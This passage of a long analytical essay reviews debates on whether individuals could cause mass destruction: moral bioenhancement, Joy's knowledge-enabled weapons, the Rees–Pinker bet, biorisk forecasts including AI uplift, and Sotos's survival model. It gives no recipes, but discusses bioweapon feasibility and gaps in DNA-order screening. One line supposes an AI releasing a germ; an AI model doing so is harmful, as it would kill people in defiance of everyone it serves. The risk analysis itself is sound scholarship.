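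Persson and Savulescu point out that pilots, doctors and chefs could kill hundreds of people, and that laws and security measures discourage them from doing so. Societies already protect themselves fairly well against people who could easily kill, and most of that protection consists of people choosing not to attack. But Persson and Savulescu do not count refraining from harm as a benefit. They have a good philosophical reason for this, since otherwise everyone would constantly be benefiting everyone else just by not killing them. Still, the definition leaves this restraint out of their comparison, even though a society's safety depends on it.

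The car example leaves out how many people each attacker can kill, which depends on the technology. The death toll depends on this as well as on the number of attackers, as it does with the weapons Bostrom considers. Suppose that a billion people drive and that each year one in ten million of them drives into a crowd and kills ten people. That makes 100 attacks and 1,000 deaths, which is terrible but far from mass destruction.

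Persson and Savulescu's better argument for the claim about societies is that an attacker can choose the weapon. Even if people could protect themselves against smallpox as easily as others could spread it, an attacker might use something harder to block. They suggested Ebola, because the only vaccine they knew of had worked in monkeys and had to be given within 30 minutes of exposure. Regulators have since approved an Ebola vaccine for people, which makes Ebola easier to defend against. Being able to choose the weapon helps an attacker only if at least one available weapon has no good defence, and finding out whether one exists requires a feasibility assessment.

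In another, weaker example, they imagine a terrorist with plutonium setting off "dirty bombs" in 20 of the world's largest cities. A dirty bomb scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, so it could contaminate part of a city but not flatten it.

Persson and Savulescu's strongest point is that some harm is permanent. Harris argued that if a madman could destroy the world with a doomsday machine, a good person could save it just as quickly by killing him first. Persson and Savulescu replied that this would save the world only until the next madman or asteroid, whereas the machine would end worthwhile life permanently. No "ultimate benefit" matches ultimate harm, because nobody can guarantee that worthwhile life will continue forever. Harris had conceded as much when he wrote that "there is no such thing as *ensuring* safety". But this argument applies only to disasters from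 which nobody can recover, so it doesn't cover the bombing of Hiroshima, a city that people rebuilt.

Destroying a society with a particular weapon may well be easier than protecting it, but the ease of killing with a car or the fragility of a body isn't enough to show this. It also depends on who can get the weapon, how many people it can kill and how well defences work.

### Harm as a means, a side effect or a mistake

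The philosopher William MacAskill is more hopeful. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he observes that people sometimes do good for its own sake but rarely do harm for its own sake. Even the worst atrocities have usually been a means to something else, or a side effect. He therefore thinks the best possible future is much more likely than the worst.

Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, grant that he is right about motives but reply that people can cause harm without wanting to. A government might use nuclear or biological weapons to gain power or wealth. People also favour themselves and those close to them, so they may do great harm to strangers for small benefits to their own side. Mistakes are also more likely to do harm than good, because a complicated system can go wrong in more ways than it can go right. Even if the best future is more likely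 than the worst, a moderately bad future could be the most likely of all.

They add that suffering can be more intense than pleasure. Hardly anyone would agree to the worst tortures in exchange for the greatest joy. Damage also tends to last, whereas a good life needs a constant supply of food, shelter and medicine.

This reply answers MacAskill's comparison of the best and worst futures well, but it shows less about side effects. People who pursue their own interests also help strangers without meaning to, as when a company develops a vaccine for profit. Persson and Savulescu acknowledged in 2019 that self-interest can lead groups into exchanges that benefit both sides. The fragility of complex systems can't settle whether the side effects of self-interest are harmful on balance, which is a question about history and economics. The reply also covers much more than deliberate misuse, since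 it includes disasters that a government causes by mistake as well as harm it intends, as when it bombs a city to win a war.

### Who would destroy the world?

In *Who would destroy the world?*, Torres (2016) argues that researchers have paid too much attention to weapons and too little to the people who might use them. Torres imagines two worlds. In world A, almost everyone has access to many kinds of weapon that could destroy the world. In world B, only one such weapon exists, and only a quarter of the population can get it. But the people of world A are pacifists and those of world B are psychopaths, so world A looks safer despite its greater access to weapons.

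Counting weapons, or even the people who have access to them, can therefore be very misleading. The number of likely attackers also depends on how many of those people are willing to attack. In a population of eight billion, world B would have two billion armed psychopaths, while world A might have no one who wanted to attack.

Torres thinks most terrorists would not want to destroy the world, because their goals require people to survive. The Irish Republican Army could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by wiping out humanity, and the Islamic State could not rule a Middle East it had destroyed. Most governments have similar reasons for restraint. North Korea's leaders would find it harder to control territory after a nuclear war had ruined the world's harvests.

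The people Torres worries about are fewer and stranger. Bostrom groups such people together as the apocalyptic residual, but Torres separates them by motive:

| Who | Why they might want mass destruction |
|---|---|
| Apocalyptic terrorists | They believe that the world must end in order to be saved |
| Some future ecoterrorists | They think that only human extinction can save the rest of nature |
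| Negative utilitarians | They want to minimise suffering, and nobody suffers if nobody exists |
| Lone killers, such as school shooters | They want to kill as many people as possible before they die |

Torres also lists superintelligent machines, but warns against thinking only about them. The philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out in 1958 that negative utilitarianism, a moral theory, seems to approve of a "world-exploder". Its followers might become dangerous only once they could get a weapon capable of killing everyone.

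People with different motives would also prefer different weapons. A negative utilitarian would want one that killed everyone, since a weapon that left injured survivors would add to the suffering. Torres suggests self-replicating nanobots. Someone like Ted Kaczynski, the American terrorist who wanted industrial civilisation to collapse, might prefer a germ or a nuclear weapon that left some people alive. Torres thinks security agencies could use these pairings to decide what to watch for. This could narrow a search, but the pairings are guesses, because most such people have not yet attempted an attack.

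World A is less safe than it first appears, however, because pacifists have accidents. In another of Torres's examples, 500 people each have a doomsday button and a 1% chance per decade of pressing it by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so within ten years is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99.

At that rate, a whole planet of well-armed pacifists would be doomed almost at once. The number of weapons and of people who have them therefore matters even when nobody wants to do harm. Torres sees no connection between good character and avoiding errors, so moral enhancement might not reduce accidents. Greater intelligence might, since studies link it to fewer accidents.

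### Objections to moral enhancement

Fenton (2010), in *The perils of failing to enhance*, pointed out that improving human motives biologically would require a great deal of new science, perhaps including drugs or genetic changes that make scientists cleverer. Yet Persson and Savulescu had objected to faster science because it gives malicious people better weapons. Fenton thought they had exaggerated this risk and underrated the benefits, and that enhanced intelligence could save humanity.

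Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *The turn for ultimate harm*, accept that the research would put humanity in more danger. They defend their pessimism by giving special weight to even very slight risks of major catastrophe. But the same weight should apply to catastrophes that science might prevent, such as asteroid impacts and epidemics, and to the dangers of the research itself. As with Bostrom's surveillance system, nobody knows whether moral enhancement would remove more risk than it added. Persson and Savulescu do not want science to stop, and suggest directing some of it towards moral enhancement.

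Harris's main objection concerned freedom. He argued that being good is a virtue only if a person could have chosen otherwise, and quoted the line from Milton's *Paradise Lost* in which God says he made humans "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Persson and Savulescu answered that morally enhanced people would act for the same reasons as the most moral people do today, and nobody thinks kind people are less free because they can't bring themselves to be cruel. If people can choose freely even when causes fully determine what they do, a treatment that made them do what they think is right more often would leave them free. If free choice requires that their choices not be fully determined, no treatment could remove it completely.

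This is a good defence of someone who chooses the treatment, but it doesn't show that a government may impose it. In 2008, Persson and Savulescu wrote that safe and effective moral enhancement should be compulsory. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* reports that they thought the people most likely to cause ultimate harm would be the least likely to volunteer, and that they have since moved away from supporting compulsion. In *Confronting Existential Risks With Voluntary Moral Bioenhancement*, Rakić and Ćirković (2016) argue that enhancement should be voluntary because compulsion could lead to totalitarian rule. But a voluntary programme would probably miss the people Torres describes.

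The dispute is clearest over the "God Machine", an imaginary computer that predicts people's decisions and blocks any decision to do something atrocious. Persson and Savulescu (2016) argue in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* that the machine would leave people extensive freedom and that protecting victims would justify the limits. Rakić and Ćirković object that it would police people's thoughts, and ask who would control it. Harris (2016) questions in *Moral Blindness* whether anything can count as moral enhancement if it takes away the possibility of choosing to try to be good.

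Even a compulsory treatment might not be enough. Bostrom thought that halving the number of willing attackers would reduce the risk only slightly, and Harris noted that on Persson and Savulescu's own account a very few attackers could be too many. Harris also thought stupidity and negligence were at least as likely as malice to cause a disaster. Persson and Savulescu agree that incompetence is a danger, and say moral enhancement may be necessary but not sufficient.

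A partly successful treatment could also make things worse. *Moral Bioenhancement and the Utilitarian Catastrophe* (2014) argues that biological methods would probably strengthen some parts of moral judgement and leave others largely unchanged. Torres's negative utilitarians illustrate the danger, since a person who felt everyone's suffering more keenly but had no more respect for other people's wish to live might become more willing to end the world.

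Coyne (2018), in *An Unfit Future*, criticises Persson and Savulescu's account of technology. They treat climate change and other environmental damage, along with weapons, as possible routes to ultimate harm. Coyne thinks the ecological crisis is more complex than they suppose. He draws on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who rejected the view that technology is a neutral tool, dangerous only when misused. For instance, pollution from making and shipping ordinary goods harms people the buyer never sees. Coyne also argues that nuclear weapons are more than tools, because the military systems around them affect how likely anyone is to use them.

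This is also a problem for the general argument, which treats a technology's design as separate from its use. A missile that officers must launch within minutes of a warning is more dangerous than one they can safely hold back, even if the officers are equally moral. Changing the system might therefore do more good than changing the people. Persson and Savulescu's best answer is that somebody has to want the change. They argue that voters in rich countries who care little about the global poor or future generations are unlikely to support laws that would help either group.

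But the same difficulty affects Persson and Savulescu's own proposal. Morally imperfect people would have to pay for the research, choose which motives to strengthen and agree to take the treatment. They call this a "boot-strapping problem" and admit that they don't see a satisfactory solution. They hope that a first small improvement would make the next one more likely.

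## Biotechnology: is knowledge enough to cause mass death?

Persson and Savulescu expected biological weapons to help give perhaps millions of people the power to destroy the world, but they did not explain how. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, had suggested an answer in 2000. Few people can make a nuclear bomb because it needs a scarce material, but Joy thought 21st-century weapons would need only knowledge, which anyone can copy.

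### Joy's warning

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that individuals and small groups could misuse genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because these technologies "will not require large facilities or rare raw materials". He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Nuclear weapons, by contrast, had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons had usually required large programmes.

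A germ would do more and more damage as it copied itself, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Businesses would also spread the knowledge, because they were developing genetic engineering for ordinary customers, whereas governments had developed nuclear weapons in secret.

In biology, Joy feared a "White Plague", named after a Frank Herbert novel in which a molecular biologist goes mad after his family is murdered and creates a contagious disease in revenge. Joy thought the world was lucky that Ted Kaczynski had been a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

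Joy was right about contagion. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that diseases from Europe killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. The claim that knowledge is enough is much harder to defend, and he gave little evidence for it. Joy had spent his career in software, where a program that works on one machine will usually work on a million others, but laboratory procedures are harder to copy.

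### Giving up research

Joy saw only one realistic solution, which he called relinquishment. People would stop developing the most dangerous technologies and limit their "pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He did not trust defences, because he thought they would take too long to build and would be at least as dangerous as the weapons.

Joy's model was the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for any other country. As he explained it, creating such weapons would take an enormous effort, but terrorists and hostile states could then copy them easily, so the United States was safer if nobody developed them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 extended the ban to other countries.

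Joy's reasoning is good, but his example is less encouraging than he believed. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention but kept its weapons programme, as the biologist Kevin Esvelt (2026) recalls in *Why bioweapons are impossible to avoid*. A year before the signing, smallpox had broken out in the Soviet city of Aralsk. The authorities concealed the outbreak for decades, and researchers later linked it to a weapons test on an island in the Aral Sea.

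Outsiders still find this hard to check. After a plague researcher died at a laboratory in Irkutsk in autumn 2026, Russia reportedly quarantined hospitals. Esvelt thought an engineered germ was one possible explanation, along with inaccurate reporting and major safety failures, but he could not tell which was right.

Joy admitted that verification would be difficult. Inspectors would have to examine private companies without exposing their trade secrets, and scientists would have to report colleagues who broke the rules. Biology is harder to inspect than nuclear physics because the same methods serve medicine, farming and weapons.

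Governments have tried a temporary form of relinquishment. In 2011 Dutch and American teams altered H5N1 bird flu to make it spread more easily, which scientists call gain-of-function research. Its defenders wanted to prepare vaccines before the virus changed naturally, while critics feared that it would escape or that terrorists would release it. The US government stopped funding these experiments in 2014 and relaxed the ban in 2017. The astronomer Martin Rees doubts that anyone could enforce such rules worldwide, any more than governments can enforce drug laws (*Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, 2021, written with the psychologist Steven Pinker).

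A narrower ban may have a better chance of success than Joy's proposal to restrict whole areas of knowledge. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at creating "mirror bacteria", which nobody had yet made and whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports their fear that such bacteria could evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants.

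### Society as a brake

Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, replied that Joy had tunnel vision, because he could see where the technology was heading but not the customers, courts, regulators and protesters who would affect its course. They compared him with the physicist R. M. Langer, who predicted in 1940 that uranium would soon heat people's homes and power their cars. As late as 1974, nuclear experts expected the United States to have about 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but it had only about 100.

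Their best example came from biotechnology. In the late 1990s, genetically modified crops looked unstoppable to both supporters and opponents. Then European regulators obstructed them, Indian protesters attacked seed companies, and consumers refused to buy the food. One company earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified maize called StarLink, then faced costs of hundreds of millions of dollars when the maize got into other crops.

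Society can stop a product because the company selling it needs customers. A boycott would not have stopped the biologist in Herbert's novel, because an attacker has nothing to sell.

Brown and Duguid had a better answer to Joy's fear of self-replication. A germ depends on its surroundings, and one that kills its hosts too efficiently destroys its own means of spreading. People can also change those surroundings through sanitation, health codes and disease tracking. Modern laboratories compete and cooperate so closely that scientists constantly watch one another's work, which makes it harder to keep a project secret.

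These limits make extinction less likely, but they don't rule out mass death. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people without running out of hosts. Brown and Duguid accepted that the threats were real and that people might do "savage things to one another" with the new technologies. They denied only that this was likely to destroy society as a whole.

Brown and Duguid also warned that exaggerating a threat can do harm. The economist Thomas Malthus predicted in the eighteenth century that population would outgrow the food supply, and his forecasts helped justify the harsh Poor Laws of the nineteenth. Brown and Duguid worried that fear of new technologies might similarly lead people to treat civil liberties as a luxury.

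### The growing pool

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord turned Joy's worry about extreme individuals into an argument about numbers. As more people gain access to a dangerous technique, he wrote, the chance that one of them has "malign intent" grows. He was especially concerned about people who want to kill everyone. He estimated a 1 in 30 chance that an engineered pandemic would cause an existential catastrophe within about a century, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation.

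If one person in ten million would release a deadly germ given the means, a group of 1,000 capable people has about a 0.01% chance of including such a person, and a group of a million has about a 10% chance. The one-in-ten-million rate is invented, but the chance rises with the size of the group whatever the rate, as long as newcomers are no less willing to kill than existing members.

It is hard to decide who counts as able to cause mass death with biotechnology. Thousands of hobbyists can do simple genetic experiments at home, but this does not mean that any of them could cause a pandemic. A cheaper technique increases the number of people who could do so only if it removes whatever was stopping them, and the argument about numbers does not show what that is.

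### Thorstad's objection

In *Exaggerating the risks* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts many of Ord's facts but denies that they support a risk as high as 1 in 30. Ord describes the spread of biotechnology and the crimes of Aum Shinrikyo, then asks what will happen when such a group is able to start a pandemic. Thorstad replies that "questions are not arguments", and that Ord still has to show that the technology will give anyone the means to end civilisation.

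Thorstad also thinks that most experts are deeply sceptical that the risk is so high. He points to a study of about 1,000 pages on the dangers of gain-of-function research, which the US government commissioned in 2014. It did not mention existential risk and modelled no disaster with more than 80 million deaths.

Killing 1% of the world's population, about 80 million people, would still be mass destruction. But 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks* guesses that a disease would have to kill about 10% before it began to threaten civilisation. Thorstad's objection therefore counts much more against Ord's estimate than against Joy's claim.

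In reply to Thorstad, the researcher Steven Byrnes pointed out that Ord was forecasting the whole century. Amateur biology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than it was in 2023, he argued, and nobody can have direct evidence about it yet. Vasco Grilo, who had reposted the essay, answered that vaccines and protective equipment will improve as well, so the overall effect is not obvious.

Others challenged the claim about what most experts believe. One reader, ClimateDoc, found that it rested on a panel of four experts and two papers with seven authors in total. Another, JWS, noted that biorisk experts in a recent forecasting study had put the risk of extinction from an engineered germ at 1%. That is lower than Ord's figure, but it doesn't suggest that the experts were deeply sceptical.

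Thorstad is right that the argument about the growing pool gives no reason to estimate the risk at 1 in 30 rather than 1 in 3,000. His critics are right that he overstated the consensus. Even if Ord's number is poorly supported, the true risk isn't necessarily tiny.

### The record of attacks

Aum Shinrikyo's attacks with nerve agents killed 22 people by Ord's count and injured thousands, but its biological programme killed nobody. The cult released anthrax bacteria in Tokyo in 1993 without making anyone ill, and its efforts with botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison, also failed.

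Thorstad criticises Ord for writing that the cult wanted to destroy humanity, because the cult meant to spare its own members. It would therefore have had to protect them from any contagious germ it released.

In autumn 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an American army laboratory had acted alone, but he died before any trial. A later review by the National Research Council found that the scientific evidence was not enough to prove where the anthrax came from.

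If the FBI was right, the attacker was a trained specialist with excellent facilities, so the case gives little support to Joy's idea that knowledge alone is enough. But his colleagues did not stop him, which counts against Brown and Duguid's claim that scientists keep watch on one another. The death toll was low partly because anthrax does not spread from person to person, so the case is weak evidence of what a contagious germ could do.

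States have killed more people with germs. Japan's attacks on China during the Second World War are the main modern example. Even so, Williams writes in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that no biological weapon is known or suspected to have killed 100,000 people.

### Skills that are hard to write down

Part of the explanation is tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by practice and can't get from written instructions. A cook can read an instruction to knead dough until it feels right, but only someone who has made bread knows how that feels. Laboratory work depends on many such judgements. Two teams can follow the same published method and get different results because one has learned to notice small signs that something is going wrong.

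Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) compares the American and Soviet programmes with smaller ones, including Aum Shinrikyo's. She argues that written information is rarely enough, because people also have to work together for years, share their failures and adapt a method to each new place. Secrecy makes this harder, because leaders divide the work so that few people understand the whole, and staff cannot ask outsiders for help.

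The Soviet programme shows how large these obstacles can be. According to Ord, it employed 9,000 scientists in more than a dozen secret laboratories at its height. Yet Thorstad quotes a specialist who concluded that in 20 years the programme never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle.

An army wants a weapon that it can store, aim and control, but someone who wanted to kill as many people as possible would not care about control. Peeter Laas, a gene technologist who agreed with Thorstad, argued that a biological attack would remain regional without a large system for spreading the germ. Jeff Kaufman replied that a contagious disease can spread from a small start. He distinguished "wildfire" pandemics, which spread too fast for people to stop, from "stealth" pandemics, which infect many people long before making them seriously ill.

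Joy's phrase "knowledge alone" covers both information, which anyone can copy in seconds, and skill, which passes slowly from one person to another. If knowledge includes the experience of a well-run team, it may be most of what an attacker needs, but it will not spread nearly as easily as Joy feared.

### If the barriers are falling

A low death toll in the past is reassuring only if the obstacles that kept it low remain. Some are clearly shrinking. Governments spent about $3 billion producing the first draft of the human genome, and by 2021 reading one person's genome cost less than $1,000. Scientists can also build some viruses from their genetic code. Rees notes that a Canadian team reported in 2018 that it had made the extinct horsepox virus, which implied that someone could make smallpox too.

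The price of reading DNA is a poor measure of how easy it is to cause a pandemic, because sequencing can become almost free while the other stages of a project stay as hard as before. A specialist team's success also doesn't show that a novice could repeat it. Better evidence would come from measuring how often people without special training complete the difficult stages, and whether new tools improve their results. Researchers have begun to run such trials with AI as the tool.

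Attackers need physical supplies as well as skill, and governments can restrict those supplies. Many companies that make DNA to order check whether customers are asking for something dangerous. Ord reports that these checks cover about 80% of orders and that new technology may make them less effective. The checks are a much weaker control than guarding fissile material, but they would be pointless if knowledge alone were enough.

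### The bet between Rees and Pinker

On Long Bets, a website for wagers about the future, Rees predicted that one case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in the space of six months, and that those six months would begin before the end of 2020. Pinker accepted the bet in 2017. The stake was $400, with the winnings going to charity.

Rees argued that by 2020 "thousands — even millions" of people would be able to cause such a catastrophe. He was less worried about organised terrorists than about "individual weirdos" with the attitude of people who write computer viruses. Pinker replied that doomsday predictions are easy to make and keep failing. He thought few people wanted senseless destruction, and fewer still had the knowledge, skill and discipline to engineer a dangerous germ. Rees answered that even one success would be too many if the damage spread worldwide.

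Then Covid-19 killed far more than a million people. Rees's bet covered "bioerror", so the deaths would count if the virus had escaped from a laboratory, but not if it had arisen naturally. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts thought the virus had come from animals. Rees and Pinker agreed that nobody could rule out a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, so they postponed the decision.

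In 2022, Rees and Pinker agreed on a rule for settling their bet, according to The Spectator's *Wuhan wager*. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two of eleven named public health agencies said that COVID-19 more likely than not came from a laboratory. The rule was based on a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020). Fewer than two agencies said this by the deadline, so Pinker won.

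Neither man thought this settled where the virus came from. Shortly before the deadline, Pinker put the chance of a laboratory leak at 60%, and Rees also thought the evidence had tilted towards one. In *Betting men*, a letter to the magazine, Pinker (2024) accepted that his victory "does not resolve the scientific question". Under the rule, the outcome depended on what health agencies were willing to say, and most had taken no position.

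The bet's result is even weaker evidence about deliberate misuse, because a leak from Wuhan would have been an accident, and Rees could have won without anyone meaning harm. His reasoning is easier to judge. If millions of people could cause a catastrophe by 2020, it is surprising that nobody did so deliberately. Either far fewer people had the ability, or hardly any of those who had it wanted to use it.

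### What forecasters expect

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people estimated various risks to humanity. They included 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and 14 specialists in biological risk. The participants discussed most questions in teams and tried to persuade one another. The organisers put the most sensitive biological questions in separate surveys, so that nobody would develop dangerous ideas while explaining an answer.

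Williams reports these median estimates for the period to 2100:

| Event | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| An engineered germ kills at least 10% of humanity | 0.8% | 3% |
| An engineered germ causes extinction | 0.01% | 1% |
| A natural germ kills at least 10% of humanity | 1% | 0.85% |
| A natural germ causes extinction | 0.0018% | 0.01% |

The survey defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. The experts' median probability that an engineered germ would kill a tenth of humanity was about four times the superforecasters', but their median for extinction was 100 times higher. Dividing each group's second median by its first gives a rough estimate of how many such catastrophes would end in extinction, which is about one in three for the experts and one in 80 for the superforecasters. Much of the disagreement was therefore about whether humanity would survive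 such a catastrophe, rather than whether someone could cause one.

Only seven biorisk experts completed the final survey, and the organisers had deliberately recruited some people who already studied extinction. The experts' answers also seem inconsistent, because they gave the higher estimates of catastrophe, yet their median forecast was that no single biological weapons event would kill 100,000 people before 2050. Williams suggests that they may not have connected their overall estimates to particular causes, or may have been thinking of other causes, such as an AI releasing a germ.

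Past accuracy also doesn't show which group to believe. When the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* appeared, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Superforecasters and experts had done about equally well, and forecasters' accuracy was almost unrelated to how much long-term danger they expected.

Newer studies cover smaller disasters, which are easier to imagine and closer to what Joy described. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, published in 2025, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. The median expert put the annual chance that people would cause an epidemic that killed 100,000, on purpose or by accident, at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI reached several levels of ability, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

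These yearly figures add up. If the risk stayed at 0.3% from 2028 to the end of the century, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be

1 − 0.997⁷³ ≈ 0.20,

or about one in five. At 1.5% a year it would be about two in three. Most of the forecasters had not expected AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but it had already done so.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers only lone attackers. It estimates that the yearly chance of such an attacker causing an epidemic could rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI helped many more science graduates make viruses and plan attacks. This would add an average of 12,000 deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave similar median estimates, but all were very uncertain.

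Forecasters have since become slightly less worried about a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Most lowered their estimates of the risk after seeing the results of a trial of AI assistance with laboratory work, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The superforecasters had predicted those results more accurately than the specialists in biosecurity and virology had.

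Experts still disagreed in autumn 2026 about what a designed virus could do. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) argued that scientists had already used AI to produce new viruses, and that governments should build several layers of defence before anyone proved that such weapons worked. The biologist Claus Wilke, who has designed viruses on computers, was more sceptical. *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon* (Belshaw, 2026) summarises his view that physics and biology make it unlikely that a virus could be both extremely lethal and extremely contagious.

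Rees and Pinker describe the bird flu viruses altered in the 2011 experiments as both more virulent and more transmissible, but none of the ferrets that caught the Dutch team's virus through the air died. This result supports Wilke, though a single experiment cannot show that the combination is impossible. A virus can kill millions without being extreme in both respects, as Covid-19 did.

Esvelt thinks vaccines and drugs would fail against a competent attacker, who, unlike natural evolution, can study them and design a germ to get around them. His warning applies most strongly to defences that target a particular germ. Well-fitting masks and clean indoor air work against a new virus much as they do against an old one, so these defences would be harder to design around.

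## A survival model that counts people and ignores mechanisms

Toby Ord argued that biotechnology becomes more dangerous as more people can use it. John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, turned much the same idea into a formula in his 2017 paper *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*. Sotos was mainly worried about engineered germs, but he called the model "mathematically indifferent" to the technology involved. The model uses only the number of people who could end civilisation and the chance that each will do so in a given year.

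Sotos uses "the end of civilisation" to mean extinction or a collapse so deep that people could no longer, for example, communicate between the stars. Some people might survive such a collapse.

### From one person to many years

Sotos writes *E* for the number of actors able to end civilisation and *P* for the yearly chance that each one does. If only one such actor exists, civilisation survives the year with a probability of 1 − *P*. If there are *E* of them and they act independently, the probability is 1 − *P* multiplied by itself *E* times. Over *y* years, the chance of survival is

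(1 − *P*)ᴱʸ.

The median survival time is the number of years after which this chance has fallen to one half. Taking logarithms gives

*y* = ln 0.5 ÷ (*E* × ln(1 − *P*)).

When *P* is small, ln(1 − *P*) is almost exactly −*P*, and ln 0.5 is about −0.7. The median is therefore about

0.7 ÷ (*E* × *P*) years.

Suppose that 1,000 people (*E*) could end civilisation and that each has a one in 100,000 chance (*P*) of doing so each year. Then *E* × *P* is 0.01, and the median survival time is about 70 years. Doubling either the number of people or the chance per person halves that time. The average is longer, at 1 ÷ (*E* × *P*) or 100 years, because a few civilisations last much longer than the rest.

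### How many people could do it?

To estimate *E* for biotechnology, Sotos counted the people who had published at least five scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. There were about 180,000. Nobody knows *P*, so he tried several values.

| Yearly chance for each person (*P*) | Yearly risk to civilisation | Median survival time |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 16% | 3.8 years |
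| One in ten million | 1.8% | 39 years |
| One in a billion | 0.018% | 3,900 years |

The first of these values looks too high for so many people. If it had been right since 2015, civilisation would have had about a 14% chance of surviving until now. At one in ten million, the chance would have been about 82%, so eleven years of survival doesn't rule out that value.

Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, also estimated *E* from wealth, in case an attacker needed to hire scientists and buy equipment. If the project cost $50 billion, about two dozen people and families could afford it. If it cost $1 billion, 2,755 could, and with *P* at one in a million the median survival time would be 251 years. He had thin evidence for the lower price, the opinion of a molecular geneticist he had once known, who thought someone with similar training could kill 95% of humanity for that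 sum.

Sotos puts *E* at about two for nuclear weapons, but they aren't necessarily a minor danger, because the two leaders he has in mind may have a much higher *P* than a typical biologist. If each leader had a 0.9% chance per year of starting a war that ended civilisation, the total risk would equal that from 180,000 biologists at one in ten million each. Given the odds Kennedy put on the Cuban missile crisis, 0.9% is not outlandish. Sotos argues that the technology with the most potential users dominates the total risk, but this is true only if users of every technology are about equally likely to cause a disaster.

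### An earlier simulation

The mathematician Cooper had already argued in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013) that any species able to travel in space would soon use its computers to work out its own genetic chemistry, and that some individual would then design a germ that killed everyone. In Cooper's simulation, as Sotos describes it, the population started at ten billion and grew by 2% a year. Each person had a one in ten million chance each year of releasing a germ, and each release killed 50% of the population. Extinction took 8,000 years on average.

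Ten billion people with those odds would release about 1,000 germs in the first year. If each germ killed half of everyone still alive, most of humanity would be dead almost at once. The survivors would last so long because there would be so few of them. A population of 100,000 would release a germ only about once a century, and at 2% growth it would have time to recover in between. Mass destruction can therefore come thousands of years before the average time to extinction. Sotos avoids this problem by counting only actors who could end civilisation in one attempt, but he then has to show that such actors exist.

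### The technical questions inside *E*

The formula contains no biology because the user has to answer the biological questions before choosing a value for *E*. Sotos counts in *E* only molecular biologists who know how to collapse civilisation, which means they can design a deadly enough germ, make it, release it so that it spreads around the world, and get past vaccines, quarantines and every other defence.

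If only one in 1,000 of the 180,000 authors could do all this, *E* would fall to 180. With *P* at one in ten million, the median survival time would then rise from 39 years to about 39,000. If no germ could end civilisation, *E* would be zero however many people wanted to try.

Publication is a poor guide to this ability. Someone can write five papers on the genetics of wheat without handling a dangerous virus, and even a virologist may lack the practical skills and the team an attack would require. The count also leaves out people who learned their skills in secret programmes and published nothing. Sotos admits that "sophisticated knowledge" has no clear definition and that this part of his argument is speculative.

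He also points out that, in the dispute over Covid-19's origin, nobody claimed that scientists in 2019 could not have engineered such a virus. He takes this to mean that some people can already make germs that spread around the world. But Covid-19 did not end civilisation, so being able to make a similar virus would not put anyone in *E*.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* groups people by training and separately estimates how many could make a virus in a laboratory, how many of those the authorities would stop, how many would try, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would die. It estimates that about 89,000 people could do the technical work without help from advanced AI, with a plausible range of 23,000 to 405,000. It also estimates that about one attack in five would become an epidemic.

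The resulting risk of 0.15% a year is about one in 60 million for each capable person. Sotos's formula then gives a median wait of about 460 years. The outcome is also different, since the central estimate is an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people, which would be mass destruction but would leave more than 99.9% of humanity alive. The two estimates of the number of capable people differ by only a factor of two, so most of the disagreement is about what those people would do and how much damage would follow.

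### Independence and constant values

Sotos assumes that the actors decide independently. If an attack needed a team of ten, however, 180,000 experts would make only 18,000 separate groups, and any member could refuse or tell the police. Actors can also influence one another. A failed attack might inspire imitators, or it might frighten governments into controls that make every later attempt harder. The formula leaves out these effects because it doesn't include failed attacks.

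The assumption that *E* and *P* never change matters even more. If *P* is one in ten million and *E* starts at 180,000 but doubles every ten years, the median survival time falls from 39 years to about 19. If instead *E* stays the same and *P* halves every ten years, perhaps because governments get better at stopping attacks, the yearly risks add up to a finite total, and civilisation has about a 77% chance of surviving this danger indefinitely.

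If the model's values stay constant, disaster is eventually certain, however small *P* is. Sotos recommends changing those values by reducing the number of actors who could cause a collapse and the chance that any of them would. He credits this approach with containing nuclear weapons for 75 years.

### When *P* varies

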